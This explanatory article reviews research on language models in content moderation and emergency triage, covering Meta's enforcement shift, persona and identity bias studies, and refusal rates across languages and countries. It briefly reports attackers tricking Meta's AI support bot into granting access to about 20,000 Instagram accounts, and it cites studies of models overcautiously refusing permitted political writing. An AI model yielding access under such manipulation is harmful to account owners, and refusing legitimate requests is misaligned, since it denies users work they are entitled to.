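Meta says that it is changing only the enforcement of its Community Standards, the content policy for its platforms, and not the policy itself. In *Bending the Rules*, Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that policy and enforcement can be separated so neatly. They start from a distinction in legal theory between rules and standards. Whoever drafts a rule, such as a speed limit of 50 miles per hour, makes the important choices in advance, while a standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, leaves those choices to whoever applies it in each case.

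They argue that Facebook's hate speech policy became steadily more rule-like until 2025, but that language models enforce it more like a standard, adapting to the context of each post. They call the result "rules by the millions", a vast number of context-specific rules that nobody drafted and no user can look up. If a model treats a slur in a rap lyric differently from the same slur in a football chant, it has in effect made a distinction that the policy may not contain.

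This flexibility is also the main attraction of language models. Meta told the Financial Times that older classifiers struggle with satire and changing slang, and that language models should handle both better. Human reviewers also used discretion, though not all in the same way.

However, a single model's errors are likely to be more alike than those of thousands of reviewers. When some reviewers are too strict about a dialect and others are lenient, some of the difference averages out, but a model that is too strict applies the same bias to every speaker. Meta's models also learned partly from reviewers' past decisions, including decisions on appeals, according to heise online, so they may reproduce any habits the reviewers shared. The company has since told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. Such a switch can change which posts stay up even if the policy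 stays the same.

### What Meta's figures measure

Most of the results in the March announcement concern fraud and impersonation. Meta's new systems found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, reduced user reports of the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%, and lowered views of advertisements with scams and other serious violations by 7%. They also caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with an error rate more than 60% lower. None of the results covers hate speech or political speech, where people disagree most about what a platform should remove.

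A lower threshold alone cannot explain the result for sexual solicitation, because Meta reports an improvement in both kinds of error. But a lower error rate does not guarantee fewer mistakes in total. If the rate is the share of innocent posts that the system removes, and the system checks five times as many posts as the reviewers did, it wrongly removes twice as many posts even at a rate 60% lower.

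Meta later said that, on average, the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans and find 10% more violations. It gave these figures for the Financial Times's story in June and to the Guardian in November, when it described them as the result of its latest tests. The average improvement is much smaller than the one for sexual solicitation. The average and the sexual solicitation figure may come from different tests, but if both hold for the same systems, the improvement in some other policy areas must be below 13%, and in some the models could be worse than people.

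The same can happen with languages. In the invented example below, the models make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers overall but 50% more in the less common languages.

| Language of the post | Mistakes by reviewers | Mistakes by language models | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely spoken | 900 | 720 | 20% fewer |
| Less common | 100 | 150 | 50% more |
| All | 1,000 | 870 | 13% fewer |

Neither the March announcement nor the November statement includes error rates by language, group of users or policy area, which are the figures needed to rule this out. European law has separate requirements on error reporting and appeals. Meta announced that the new systems work in the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, but a model can cover a language without handling it well. OpenAI gave the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard the same general knowledge exam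 in 14 languages, and at the highest reasoning setting it scored 85% in Spanish, 73% in Swahili and 60% in Yoruba. OpenAI did not test how well the model applies a policy in these languages.

Meta also did not explain, in the announcement or the statement, who decided what counted as a mistake. It could have compared the models with a panel of policy experts, the majority view of ordinary reviewers, or the outcomes of appeals, and each method would give a different number. Counting successful appeals, for instance, would miss every wrongful removal that the user did not contest.

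Meta's estimates of the prevalence of violations depend heavily on how people label samples of content. In the last quarter of 2025, its estimate for adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose by roughly half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and review procedures, which had altered how people labelled the samples. Meta now also uses AI to help measure prevalence. If the measuring system misses the same violations as the system that removes posts, those violations will not appear in the published figures.

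### What employees report

On 25 November 2026, the Guardian published interviews with Meta employees who described the change as a failure. Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports that they complained the AI systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and often remove posts that should stay up. One called the situation "really a mess" and described trying to contact certain teams about a problem and learning that they no longer existed. Some of the remaining teams have lost at least half their staff, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (bdnews24.com, 2026).

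The employees also said that users now find it harder to get a wrongful removal reversed. One told the Guardian that even people who know somebody at Meta struggle to reach a person who can help, especially in a complicated case. A platform that weakens its appeals should also remove less. If a wrongful removal used to be as bad as a miss and slower appeals make it twice as bad, the formula in the first section raises the threshold for removal from 50% to 67%.

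Meta now offers users an AI support assistant that usually responds within five seconds and can help them understand why Meta removed a post and how to appeal. This may well be an improvement for people who only need to find the right form, but it also creates new risks. Hutchinson reports that hackers broke into about 20,000 Instagram accounts by tricking Meta's AI support bot into giving them access.

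The press reports do not name the employees, and a handful of interviews cannot establish how often the models err. People whose colleagues have just lost their jobs may also judge the technology that replaced them harshly. But staff had already told the Financial Times in June that the models blocked or hid harmless posts, that the company was moving too fast and that it lacked adequate measures of performance. Meta rejected that criticism. The employees' account and Meta's averages can both be true, since a model could do better than reviewers on the many simple cases and worse on the difficult ones that employees hear about.

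Some employees suggested that opaque AI systems can obscure contentious decisions about political content. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the 2025 rate. The figures do not show that AI caused the increase. They cover only the cases the group recorded, and could also have risen because more users reported takedowns or political events led to more disputes.

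Meta replied that the same rules apply to everyone and that claims of enforcement based on political affiliation or advocacy are "baseless". This reply addresses deliberate favouritism, but a model can also treat political groups differently without anyone intending it. Researchers have to test for that by experiment.

### The Oversight Board

The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions independently, responded within days of the March announcement. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed several possible benefits. Better models could wrongly remove fewer posts, give users clearer explanations and improve moderation in languages with little training data. They could also find violations on a scale human reviewers cannot match, and spare reviewers some of the most disturbing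 material. That last benefit matters because, as Dupré notes, Meta has long sent such work to poorly paid contractors in Kenya.

The co-chairs also warned that AI systems still handle sarcasm, humour and coded language poorly, and may carry biases or invent facts. They wrote that such failures could be disastrous during a fast-moving crisis. They worried that language models would in effect decide which speech stays online, without human rights necessarily being central to those decisions. They asked Meta for regular audits based on actual performance, and urged it to publish its test results, including how the models perform across cultures and in conflict zones. The average figures that Meta gave the press in June and November fall well short of what the co-chairs requested.

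Research the Board published in July found that popular language models refused to write political criticism of repressive regimes more than twice as often as criticism of governments deemed more democratic, according to MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta's Oversight Board says* (2026). The study concerned what models will write, so it is only indirect evidence about what they would remove.

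On 1 October the Oversight Board opened an inquiry into language models in moderation, aiming to write guidance for the whole industry. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), it asked the public how the models compare with classifiers and human reviewers, when a case should go to a person, how appeals should work and how outsiders could audit the systems. The Board has had early access to Meta's system, so it has a better basis for assessing the system than any other outside body is known to have. But the access is confidential, so readers of the Board's report may not be able to check everything it relies on.

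One answer came from CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that works against online antisemitism. It cited an AI-generated Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with a caption that combined the number six million with a juice box emoji. "Juice" sounds like "Jews", so users who know the code read the caption as a celebration of the Holocaust, but a system that takes the emoji literally could miss that meaning. CyberWell wants models to catch such posts, whereas the employees who spoke to the Guardian mainly complained of posts wrongly removed. A platform that acts on weaker hints of a hidden meaning risks making more of these wrongful removals. As of early December 2026, the Board had not published its report.

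## Whose view of hateful or political speech a model applies

A platform can have the same written rules for everybody and still treat insults to conservatives more harshly than insults to liberals if its moderation model rates insults to conservatives as more hateful. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025), a University of Queensland study, tested how far political views can shift a model's decisions. The researchers used persona prompts to have six language models judge the same text and memes while answering as people with different politics. Overall accuracy barely changed in most of the models, but the mix of mistakes changed.

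### Extreme personas as moderators

The team took 200,000 computer-generated descriptions of people from PersonaHub, a public collection. Each model answered the 62-item Political Compass Test in the role of each person. The answers placed every persona on a map with one axis for economic views, from left to right, and one for social views, from authoritarian to libertarian. The positions reflect what a model says in a role rather than what real schoolteachers or musicians think.

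For each model, the researchers picked 100 extreme and consistent personas from each corner of the map. They also picked a second set of 200 from the far economic left and 200 from the far right. Three text models judged 10,000 statements from a hate speech dataset, and three models that can also read images judged 458 memes. The text models then judged 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups.

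Personas generally had little effect on accuracy, the share of items a model labels correctly. The text model Qwen2.5-32B was 80.8% accurate without a persona and 81.3% accurate on average with one. The main exception was a small image model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose accuracy fell from 63.8% to 57.3% and which flagged very few memes under any persona.

Llama 3.1 70B, the larger of the two Llama models, had stable accuracy across personas, but its recall, the share of hateful statements it flagged, varied. Recall was 73.8% with authoritarian-right personas and 83.5% with libertarian-left personas, while precision fell from 51.1% to 49.5%. These rates imply that about 2,180 of the 10,000 statements were hateful according to the dataset's labels, which gives the following approximate counts.

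| Llama 3.1 70B, per 10,000 statements | Authoritarian-right personas | Libertarian-left personas |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful statements missed | 570 | 360 |
| Harmless statements flagged | 1,540 | 1,850 |
| All errors | 2,110 | 2,210 |
| Accuracy | 78.9% | 77.9% |

Accuracy counts both kinds of error together, so the fall in misses offsets most of the increase in wrongful flags. A platform that tracked only accuracy would see a change of one percentage point, while its users would get 20% more wrongful flags and 37% fewer missed attacks. Someone who thinks a miss is more than about 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful flag should prefer the libertarian-left personas, and anyone else should prefer the authoritarian-right ones. Choosing a persona therefore has much the same effect as choosing a flagging threshold.

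Civelli and colleagues conclude that models flag more content when given left-leaning personas. Five of the six models flagged the most with libertarian-left personas, but Qwen2.5-32B flagged the least with authoritarian-left personas, so economic views alone do not explain the differences.

An earlier study by the same team, *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (Civelli, Bernardelle and Demartini, 2025), found almost no effect. It measured agreement between 60 personas with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On one set of memes, the average kappa was 0.86 for personas from the same corner of the political map and 0.85 for personas from different corners. The later study included the same small model, Idefics3, and found a similarly small gap.

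The new evidence came mostly from larger models. On the 10,000 statements, the gap in kappa between same-corner and different-corner pairs was 0.01 for the smaller Llama model and 0.04 for the larger one. Comparing two sizes of one model family gives only weak evidence for a general trend, and all six models date from 2024 or early 2025.

### Attacks on the left and on the right

A persona's politics mattered far more when the posts were political. The table gives the share of hateful Reddit posts that each Llama model flagged under left-wing and right-wing personas.

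| Target of the post | Smaller Llama, left | Smaller Llama, right | Larger Llama, left | Larger Llama, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wingers | 61% | 42% | 61% | 41% |
| Democrats | 55% | 42% | 65% | 49% |
| Right-wingers | 57% | 43% | 63% | 76% |
| Republicans | 51% | 41% | 56% | 68% |

In the smaller model, left-wing personas were stricter about attacks on every target. In the larger one, left-wing and right-wing personas were each stricter about attacks on their own side, and Qwen2.5-32B showed the same pattern. All 688 posts were labelled hateful, so a persona could err only by letting one through. The test therefore cannot show whether the personas would also wrongly flag ordinary criticism of their own side, which a platform would need to know before moderating an election campaign.

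In the University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026), team leader Gianluca Demartini warns that language models may favour certain perspectives when they identify hateful comments. The experiment supports this only in part, because it measured how much a prompt can change a model's judgements, and few platforms would tell their moderation system to answer as a political extremist. Research by Feng and others (2023), which Civelli and colleagues cite, is stronger evidence that a model can be biased without such a prompt. It found that models pick up political leanings from their training text, and that these affect how well they detect hate speech against different groups.

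### Speech by and about minorities

Concern about whose speech gets flagged predates the use of language models in moderation. Sap and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that people who labelled tweets tended to rate African American English as more toxic. Classifiers trained on such labels were up to twice as likely to label tweets in that dialect offensive. Labellers marked fewer of these tweets as offensive when told which dialect they were in, so at least some of the bias came from how people had read them. A later section covers subsequent research on dialect in language models' criminal verdicts.

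A newer audit, *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, looked at the subject of the text instead of its dialect. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025) sent seven datasets to five moderation services, including OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's. For each group, they divided the false positive rate for text about that group by the rate for all text. A service that wrongly flags 6% of harmless text about disability and 4% of harmless text overall has a ratio of 1.5.

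The services wrongly flagged text about seven of the nine groups more often than other text, with slight variation between services. The exceptions were straight people and Christians. Even text about men and white people was wrongly flagged more often, so part of the problem is that these systems are more likely to flag any mention of identity. A sentence such as "I'm gay" can trigger a flag because words for minorities often appear in online abuse, and a model can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse.

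Services also tended to flag text about disability as self-harm, but text about non-Christian religions as hateful or violent. A platform could therefore lower its overall error rate for hate speech and still remove too many posts by disabled people, because those errors occur under its self-harm rule. Proebsting and colleagues deliberately measured only wrongful flags, so a service could do well on their test by letting through abuse that may drive members of the same groups off a platform.

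Slurs make this problem harder because the people they target sometimes reclaim them as friendly or defiant names for themselves. In the nearest test, Fasching and Lelkes at the University of Pennsylvania had several systems rate 1.3 million artificial sentences. According to the university's Annenberg School for Communication, a minority of the sentences were neutral or positive, and some of these praised a group while using a slur for it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service still treated the slur as harmful, while other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment.

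Either approach may be reasonable, depending on the site. A site for children might want to ban the word in every context, while a forum for gay men might want to allow some uses. Whether a slur is reclaimed depends largely on who uses it and to whom, but artificial sentences have no speaker. A moderation model that receives only the text of a post has the same problem. Giving it the user's identity might help, but the platform would then have to collect sensitive data and hold different people to different rules.

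### What models decline to write

Two 2026 studies show that models also treat languages and countries differently. Both concern what models refuse to write, so they are only indirect evidence about which posts models would remove from a platform.

In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues sent 1,118 sensitive statements and questions in 13 languages to 15 models, reaching the online ones through connections in 12 countries, and collected over 700,000 answers. They counted both outright refusals and "soft moderation", such as evasive answers, heavy disclaimers and false information. The combined rate was highest in Zulu, at 33.8%, and lowest in Portuguese, at 22.4%. German had the most outright refusals, but soft moderation in only 14.3% of answers, compared with 24.9% in Zulu. The researchers suspect that models are overcautious in Zulu because they have seen little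 of it in training.

A user's location mattered less on average. Requests from Russia led to refusals or soft moderation 33.0% of the time, compared with 29.8% for all locations. This gap may partly reflect which models were available in Russia. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had the highest rate of any model (38.4%), was available there, but GPT-4.1, which had the lowest (20.6%), was not. Location made a much larger difference in some individual results. Gemini 2.5 Flash restricted more than half of its answers about German politics when the request came from India, but only about 29% when it came from Brazil.

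The definition of soft moderation is open to dispute. When a user wrote that gay people were a burden on society and Gemini 2.0 Flash strongly disagreed, Lipphardt and colleagues counted the reply as soft moderation because the model did not go along with the user's view, but others would say it simply answered. The results also depended on the classifier, since the team's own found soft moderation in 54% of answers, while two general language models found it in about 16% and 17%. People who checked over 12,000 of the classifications mostly agreed with the team's classifier, but they too had to decide whether arguing back counts as soft moderation.

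The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) uses a simpler measure, how often models refuse requests. In March 2026 the Board asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising those in power. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or hardly enforce them. The Board asked in English from Australia and repeated each request five times. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones.

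The average hides large differences between models, as these examples show.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

There can be a good reason to refuse. Carrying a flyer against the king of Thailand is more dangerous than carrying one against King Charles, and some models mentioned this kind of risk. Most models also refused flyers more often than poems, which fits a concern for protesters' safety. But the models' explanations were unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, sometimes suggesting that it would not write one against any political leader, yet it wrote all five against Donald Trump.

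Local law cannot fully explain the refusals either, since Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate despite its strong protection of free speech. The Board says it cannot tell whether the gap came from training data, deliberate restrictions or something else. It also did not find a general reluctance to discuss repressive governments, since the models refused 41% of the time for both groups of places when it asked for opinions instead of flyers and poems.

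### One set of values on many platforms

These findings support an argument that a model's built-in values are a safety concern, even if each decision looks harmless. The same model can run on many platforms, so its leanings repeat on all of them. Those leanings can also change with an update, and may override a platform's written policy.

When platforms share a moderation model, users have fewer places to get a different decision, whether they are dissidents or abusers. Suppose a borderline post has a 30% chance of removal on each of three platforms. If the platforms decide independently, the chance that all three remove it is 2.7%. If they use the same model and policy, and the model always makes the same decision on this post, that chance is 30%. The chance that the post stays up on all three also rises, from 34% to 70%, which is harmful if the post is a disguised threat.

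Real platforms have different policies and often different models, which weakens the effect. PsyPost, reporting on the Pennsylvania study, notes that one system can flag a post that another accepts, and that systems disagree especially strongly about attacks on certain groups. A platform can therefore partly choose its values by choosing its supplier, perhaps without knowing it. The Oversight Board argues that restrictions in an underlying model could carry over into every product built on it and be hard to undo, but it tested the models, not the products.

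There is more direct evidence that changing models can matter. In the Board's test, a business that moved from Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3 Pro would have gone from no refusals to refusing 30% of requests about the restrictive places. It could hardly have predicted this from the model's name. Companies also replace human moderators, but rarely all at once with people of a different outlook.

There is also some evidence that built-in values can override instructions. The Board told every model to follow the user's instructions exactly, but most still refused some requests. That instruction was a single general sentence, so a detailed moderation policy might work better. The Queensland team did not test whether such a policy would reduce the effect of its personas.

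Human moderators also disagree. Civelli and colleagues cite research in which people's beliefs and identities influenced what they labelled as hate speech, and such people supply the "correct" answers in these tests. Such disagreement is a good reply to anyone who compares language models with an imagined neutral moderator. It is a weaker reply to the worry about scale, because disagreement among moderators shows which cases are hard, whereas a single model may give the same answer every time.

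Platforms could recreate some of that disagreement by running several personas on each post and sending split decisions to a person. They would need to define a split carefully, because in the Queensland study at least one of the 400 personas disagreed with the rest on 42% of the statements that the larger Llama judged, far too many for people to review. A platform might use only a few personas, or require a larger minority before counting a decision as split.

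Defenders of language models can also point out that anyone with access can read the written policy and test the model. An auditor could run an identity-swap test on 10,000 posts about Republicans or Democrats, which nobody could do with thousands of contractors. This is an advantage only if somebody runs the test and looks at each kind of error separately. Reading the policy alone would not have revealed any of the shifts in the Queensland study.

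In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy about companies that secretly train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, calls the premise that companies do this speculative but considers the Board's finding a real problem. The Board's results could arise without anyone intending them, so a rule aimed only at deliberate distortion might not cover them.

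### When instructions and judgement diverge

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, addresses conflicts between instructions and a model's own judgement. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, says that models should use good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. A chain of command settles conflicts between instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

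In moderation, this seems to favour the platform. If the platform's policy bans every slur, the model should apply the ban even to a quoted slur it would judge harmless, as long as this stays within OpenAI's boundaries. Under the Spec, models should also make errors and risks visible and not evade monitoring or correction, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). A model could therefore point out that the ban penalises victims of abuse, but it should not quietly enforce a different rule.

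If the policy does not mention quoted slurs, the model has to infer what the platform would want, and the model's learned preferences then matter most. The update adds a default of following relevant social norms, but this may give little guidance on a global platform. For example, norms about mocking a king differ between Thailand and Britain, and a model that applied the Thai norm to users elsewhere would do what the Oversight Board objects to.

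The Spec also describes a goal, not measured behaviour. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's statement that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in practice and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about difficult cases. Reclaimed slurs and harsh jokes about politicians are usually difficult cases.

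## Emergency triage tests in which only the patient's identity changes

If a language model that helps rate how urgently emergency patients need care is biased against a group, seriously ill members of that group may wait too long. Researchers have tested for this bias by changing traits such as the patient's sex, race or income while keeping the rest of the case the same. Some recommendations changed a great deal, but the effects on urgency ratings were mostly smaller, differed between models and are easy to confuse with random variation.

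### The five levels and the tools in use

US nurses mostly use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI). It has been the national standard for more than twenty years, according to *Is ESI Dead?* (2026), an ACEP conference session for emergency doctors. Level 1 is for patients who need immediate life-saving treatment, and level 2 is for others who should not wait. Nurses sort everyone else by how many resources, such as blood tests or scans, they expect the patient to need: several for level 3, one for level 4 and none for level 5.

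The distinction between levels 2 and 3 matters most. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) examined 407,428 visits to a Boston hospital, where nurses had rated 34% of patients at level 2 and 54% at level 3. Nurses choose between the two levels partly on their overall impression of the patient. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues explain in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* that the choice has a large effect on waiting, because staff see high-urgency patients first and often send low-urgency patients to a fast-track area, so those at level 3 typically wait longest.

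Levin and colleagues, several of whom work for the group that makes the tool, evaluated TriageGO in three emergency departments. The tool estimates three risks for each patient: death or intensive care, emergency surgery, and hospital admission. It bases these estimates on age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, medical problems and mode of arrival, but not race. If either of the first two risks exceeds a threshold, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise it recommends level 3, 4 or 5, depending on the risk of admission. The nurse sees the recommendation with an explanation and can choose another level.

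After the departments adopted TriageGO, the share of visits rated less urgent (levels 4 and 5) rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, and the median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes. The number of visits at levels 1 and 2 stayed at about 22,700, although total visits rose by more than 7,000. The evaluation covers speed and money, but not whether the lower ratings were distributed evenly across different groups.

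UMass Memorial began piloting another product, KATE AI, at two Massachusetts hospital sites in 2023 and later decided to use it in seven emergency departments, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *UMass Memorial expands AI triage tool to 5 more hospitals*. The tool alerts nurses when their rating does not fit the patient's apparent risk. Becker's Hospital Review also reports that nurses at Inspira Health under-triaged 51.1% of high-risk cases before Inspira adopted the tool in 2024.

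Other tools are still research prototypes. *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes a model that predicted hospital admissions for nearly 50,000 visits. The researchers compared it with more than 500 nurses but had not yet tested it in live use.

In *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies and found that AI models distinguish high-risk from low-risk adults well, but did not find that they improve patients' outcomes. They projected that AI triage could miss 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses per 10,000 visits and wrongly escalate 45 to 120 more patients. If the low ends of these ranges go together, and the high ends do too, there would be three or four more needless escalations for each avoided miss. That trade would be worthwhile for anyone who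 considers a miss more than four times as bad as a needless escalation.

The identity-swap studies below tested general-purpose language models, which hospitals have only begun to pilot for triage. The studies did not test TriageGO or KATE AI.

### One case with many identities

In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 500 short emergency cases, and two doctors checked 200 of them. Each case appeared once without an identity label and 23 times with one, such as Black, homeless, bisexual or high-income. For each version, nine models, including GPT-4o and several Llama and Qwen models, decided whether the case was urgent, what tests to run, whether to admit the patient, and whether the patient needed a mental health assessment.

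This preprint was based on 432,000 answers. The final study, in *Nature Medicine*, used 1,000 cases, half of them real, with 32 patient backgrounds. It collected over 1.7 million answers, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025).

Changing the patient's identity had little effect on urgency scores in the preprint. The labels Black, Native American, homeless and transgender raised the average score by 0.015 to 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Models recommended hospital admission more often for Black, Arab, homeless and transgender patients. They recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients and less testing for low-income patients.

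Mental health recommendations changed far more. Labels for homeless, gay, bisexual and transgender patients raised the average score by 0.025 to 0.322. In the final study, models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times more often than clinically indicated, according to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025). *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* instead presents the same figure as a comparison with other groups. A comparison with clinical need does not measure the gap between groups, because a model could recommend too many assessments for everybody.

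### Which differences medicine could justify

Omar and colleagues accept that depression is more common among LGBTQIA+ and homeless people, which might justify asking about it more often. A doctor might also have good reason to admit a homeless patient who has nowhere to recover.

Neither reason applies to one of the preprint's examples, in which a 45-year-old hurt their back lifting a heavy box. At least five of the nine models recommended a mental health assessment when the case described the patient as gay, bisexual or transgender, though two doctors saw no need for one. The label "heterosexual" had the same effect in this case and in three of the four other published examples. The models therefore seem to react partly to any mention of sexuality, much as moderation services are more likely to flag text that mentions identity.

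The differences by income are harder to defend. Wealth does not change what a scan can reveal, so the same symptoms should lead to the same scan. The models may have learned from their training text which patients usually get scans, and that depends partly on who can pay. Omar and colleagues concluded that neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported differences as large as those they found.

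The researchers also challenged GPT-4o on 40 mental health recommendations that it had made only when the case included an identity label. It reversed 20 of the 30 in which it had cited the patient's identity, and four of the other ten. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that prompting reduced GPT-4o's bias in 67% of cases, which matches the reversal rate for the first group, but the rate for all 40 was 60%. It is unclear from this exercise whether GPT-4o would also have withdrawn a sound recommendation if challenged in the same way.

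### Swapping sex in real emergency records

Young and Matthews built their cases from real records at the Boston hospital, adding invented first names because the records contain none. The two versions in each of the 9,346 pairs differed only in the patient's sex and first name, and the new name matched the patient's race. Five models assigned an ESI level to each version.

The table gives each model's flip rate, and the next two columns split the flips by direction, using the ratios reported in the paper. The last column gives the flip rate after Young and Matthews removed the name, age and sex from both versions.

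| Model | Flip rate after swapping sex | Woman rated less urgent | Man rated less urgent | Flip rate with identity removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 11.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 6.1% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% | 63.5% |

DeepSeek and Gemini were clearly biased against women. For patients with chest pain, DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man less urgent in only 10. Nemotron had by far the highest flip rate but was only slightly biased against men.

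Part of the difference for chest pain might have a medical basis. Heart attacks are more common in men than in women of the same age, so a model could reasonably estimate a lower risk for the woman. But a lower risk justifies a lower rating only if it falls below the threshold for action. At the first section's threshold of 4.8%, a man with a 10% risk and a woman with a 6% risk should both get urgent care.

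Gemini's bias against women also grew with the patient's age. Among patients aged 18 to 44, it rated the man less urgent slightly more often, but from age 65 it rated the woman less urgent about twice as often as the man. Young and Matthews contrast this with research on heart attacks in which women under 50 fared worst compared with men. An auditor who checked only whether younger women were disadvantaged could miss Gemini's bias.

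The kind of check Northpointe used to defend COMPAS would also have missed DeepSeek's bias. Among patients with the same DeepSeek rating, the hospital's admission rates for women and men differed by at most 1.3 percentage points.

### Why a flip rate needs a baseline

Young and Matthews set the models to choose the most likely word every time, which reduces variation between runs but does not always eliminate it. They ran 500 identical cases twice on Gemini, using a different company's servers from the main Gemini test, and only 0.4% of the answers changed. They did not repeat this check on the other four models.

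The last column of the table is a rough substitute. Once the name, age, sex and gendered pronouns are removed, the two versions of a case should be identical, so any remaining flips should be noise. By this measure, almost none of Gemini's flips were noise, but almost all of DeepSeek's could have been. Nemotron changed its answer more often between these matching texts than when the sex differed. However, removing a patient's age can make a case harder to judge, which may add noise.

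DeepSeek can still be biased, because noise alone should push women and men down equally often. Suppose a model hesitates between levels 2 and 3 for a patient with stomach pain. It chooses level 2 in 60% of runs if the patient is a man and in 50% if the patient is a woman. If a tester runs each version once, the possible results are:

Woman rated less urgent: 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%

Man rated less urgent: 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%

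Flip rate: 30% + 20% = 50%

Running the man's version twice would also produce different answers 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and running the woman's version twice would do so 50% of the time. The swap therefore adds almost nothing to the flip rate, although it cuts the woman's chance of an urgent rating by 10 percentage points. The difference between the two directions, 30% minus 20%, recovers those 10 points. This works for any two probabilities. If the man's chance of level 2 is m and the woman's is w,

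m × (1 − w) − w × (1 − m) = m − w

In the sex-swap test, this difference is 4.4 percentage points against women for DeepSeek and 1.7 for Gemini. Guerra-Adames and others studied a Bordeaux hospital and found a roughly 2.1% excess of lower ratings for women. Young and Matthews call their own effects much larger, but they compare that percentage with ratios such as DeepSeek's 2.15 to 1. The effects are similar in size when expressed as differences.

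A difference between averages can miss biases that cancel each other out. Suppose a model always rates 10 of 100 older women one level less urgent than identical men, and always rates 10 of 100 younger women one level more urgent. The average difference between women and men is zero, yet 10% of the pairs flip, and the same pairs flip on every run. GPT-4.1 Nano showed a milder version of this pattern, leaning against men under 45 and women aged 65 or over, which largely cancelled out in its overall result.

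Omar and colleagues avoid such cancellation by averaging the size of each group's difference from the unlabelled cases, ignoring its direction. But random variation also produces differences, so even an unbiased model would score above zero. The models' urgency scores ranged from 0.7% to 2.3%, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not control for variation between runs. Noise could therefore explain part of those scores, but it much less plausibly explains the highest mental health score, 25%.

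### Removing identity or telling the model to ignore it

Removing the patient's name, age and sex almost eliminated the cases in which Gemini changed its rating when only the patient's identity changed, and barely reduced its agreement with the nurses' ratings. It also removed DeepSeek's lean against women, but DeepSeek then agreed less with the nurses. Removing age may explain part of that drop, because doctors often need it to judge a patient's risk.

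Young and Matthews also told the models to use only clinical signs and ignore demographics. This reduced Gemini's lean against women but hardly changed DeepSeek's. Mistral's flip rate rose from 12.7% to 34.3%, and GPT-4.1 Nano's from 9.9% to 38.1%. The researchers suggest that the instruction may draw the model's attention to the traits it should ignore. Without repeated runs under the new prompt, the increases could also be noise.

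When asked to reason step by step, all five models agreed less with the nurses, and the flip rate rose in every model except Gemini, which put 93% of patients at level 1. A department that followed Gemini's ratings would have had almost no basis for deciding whom to treat first.

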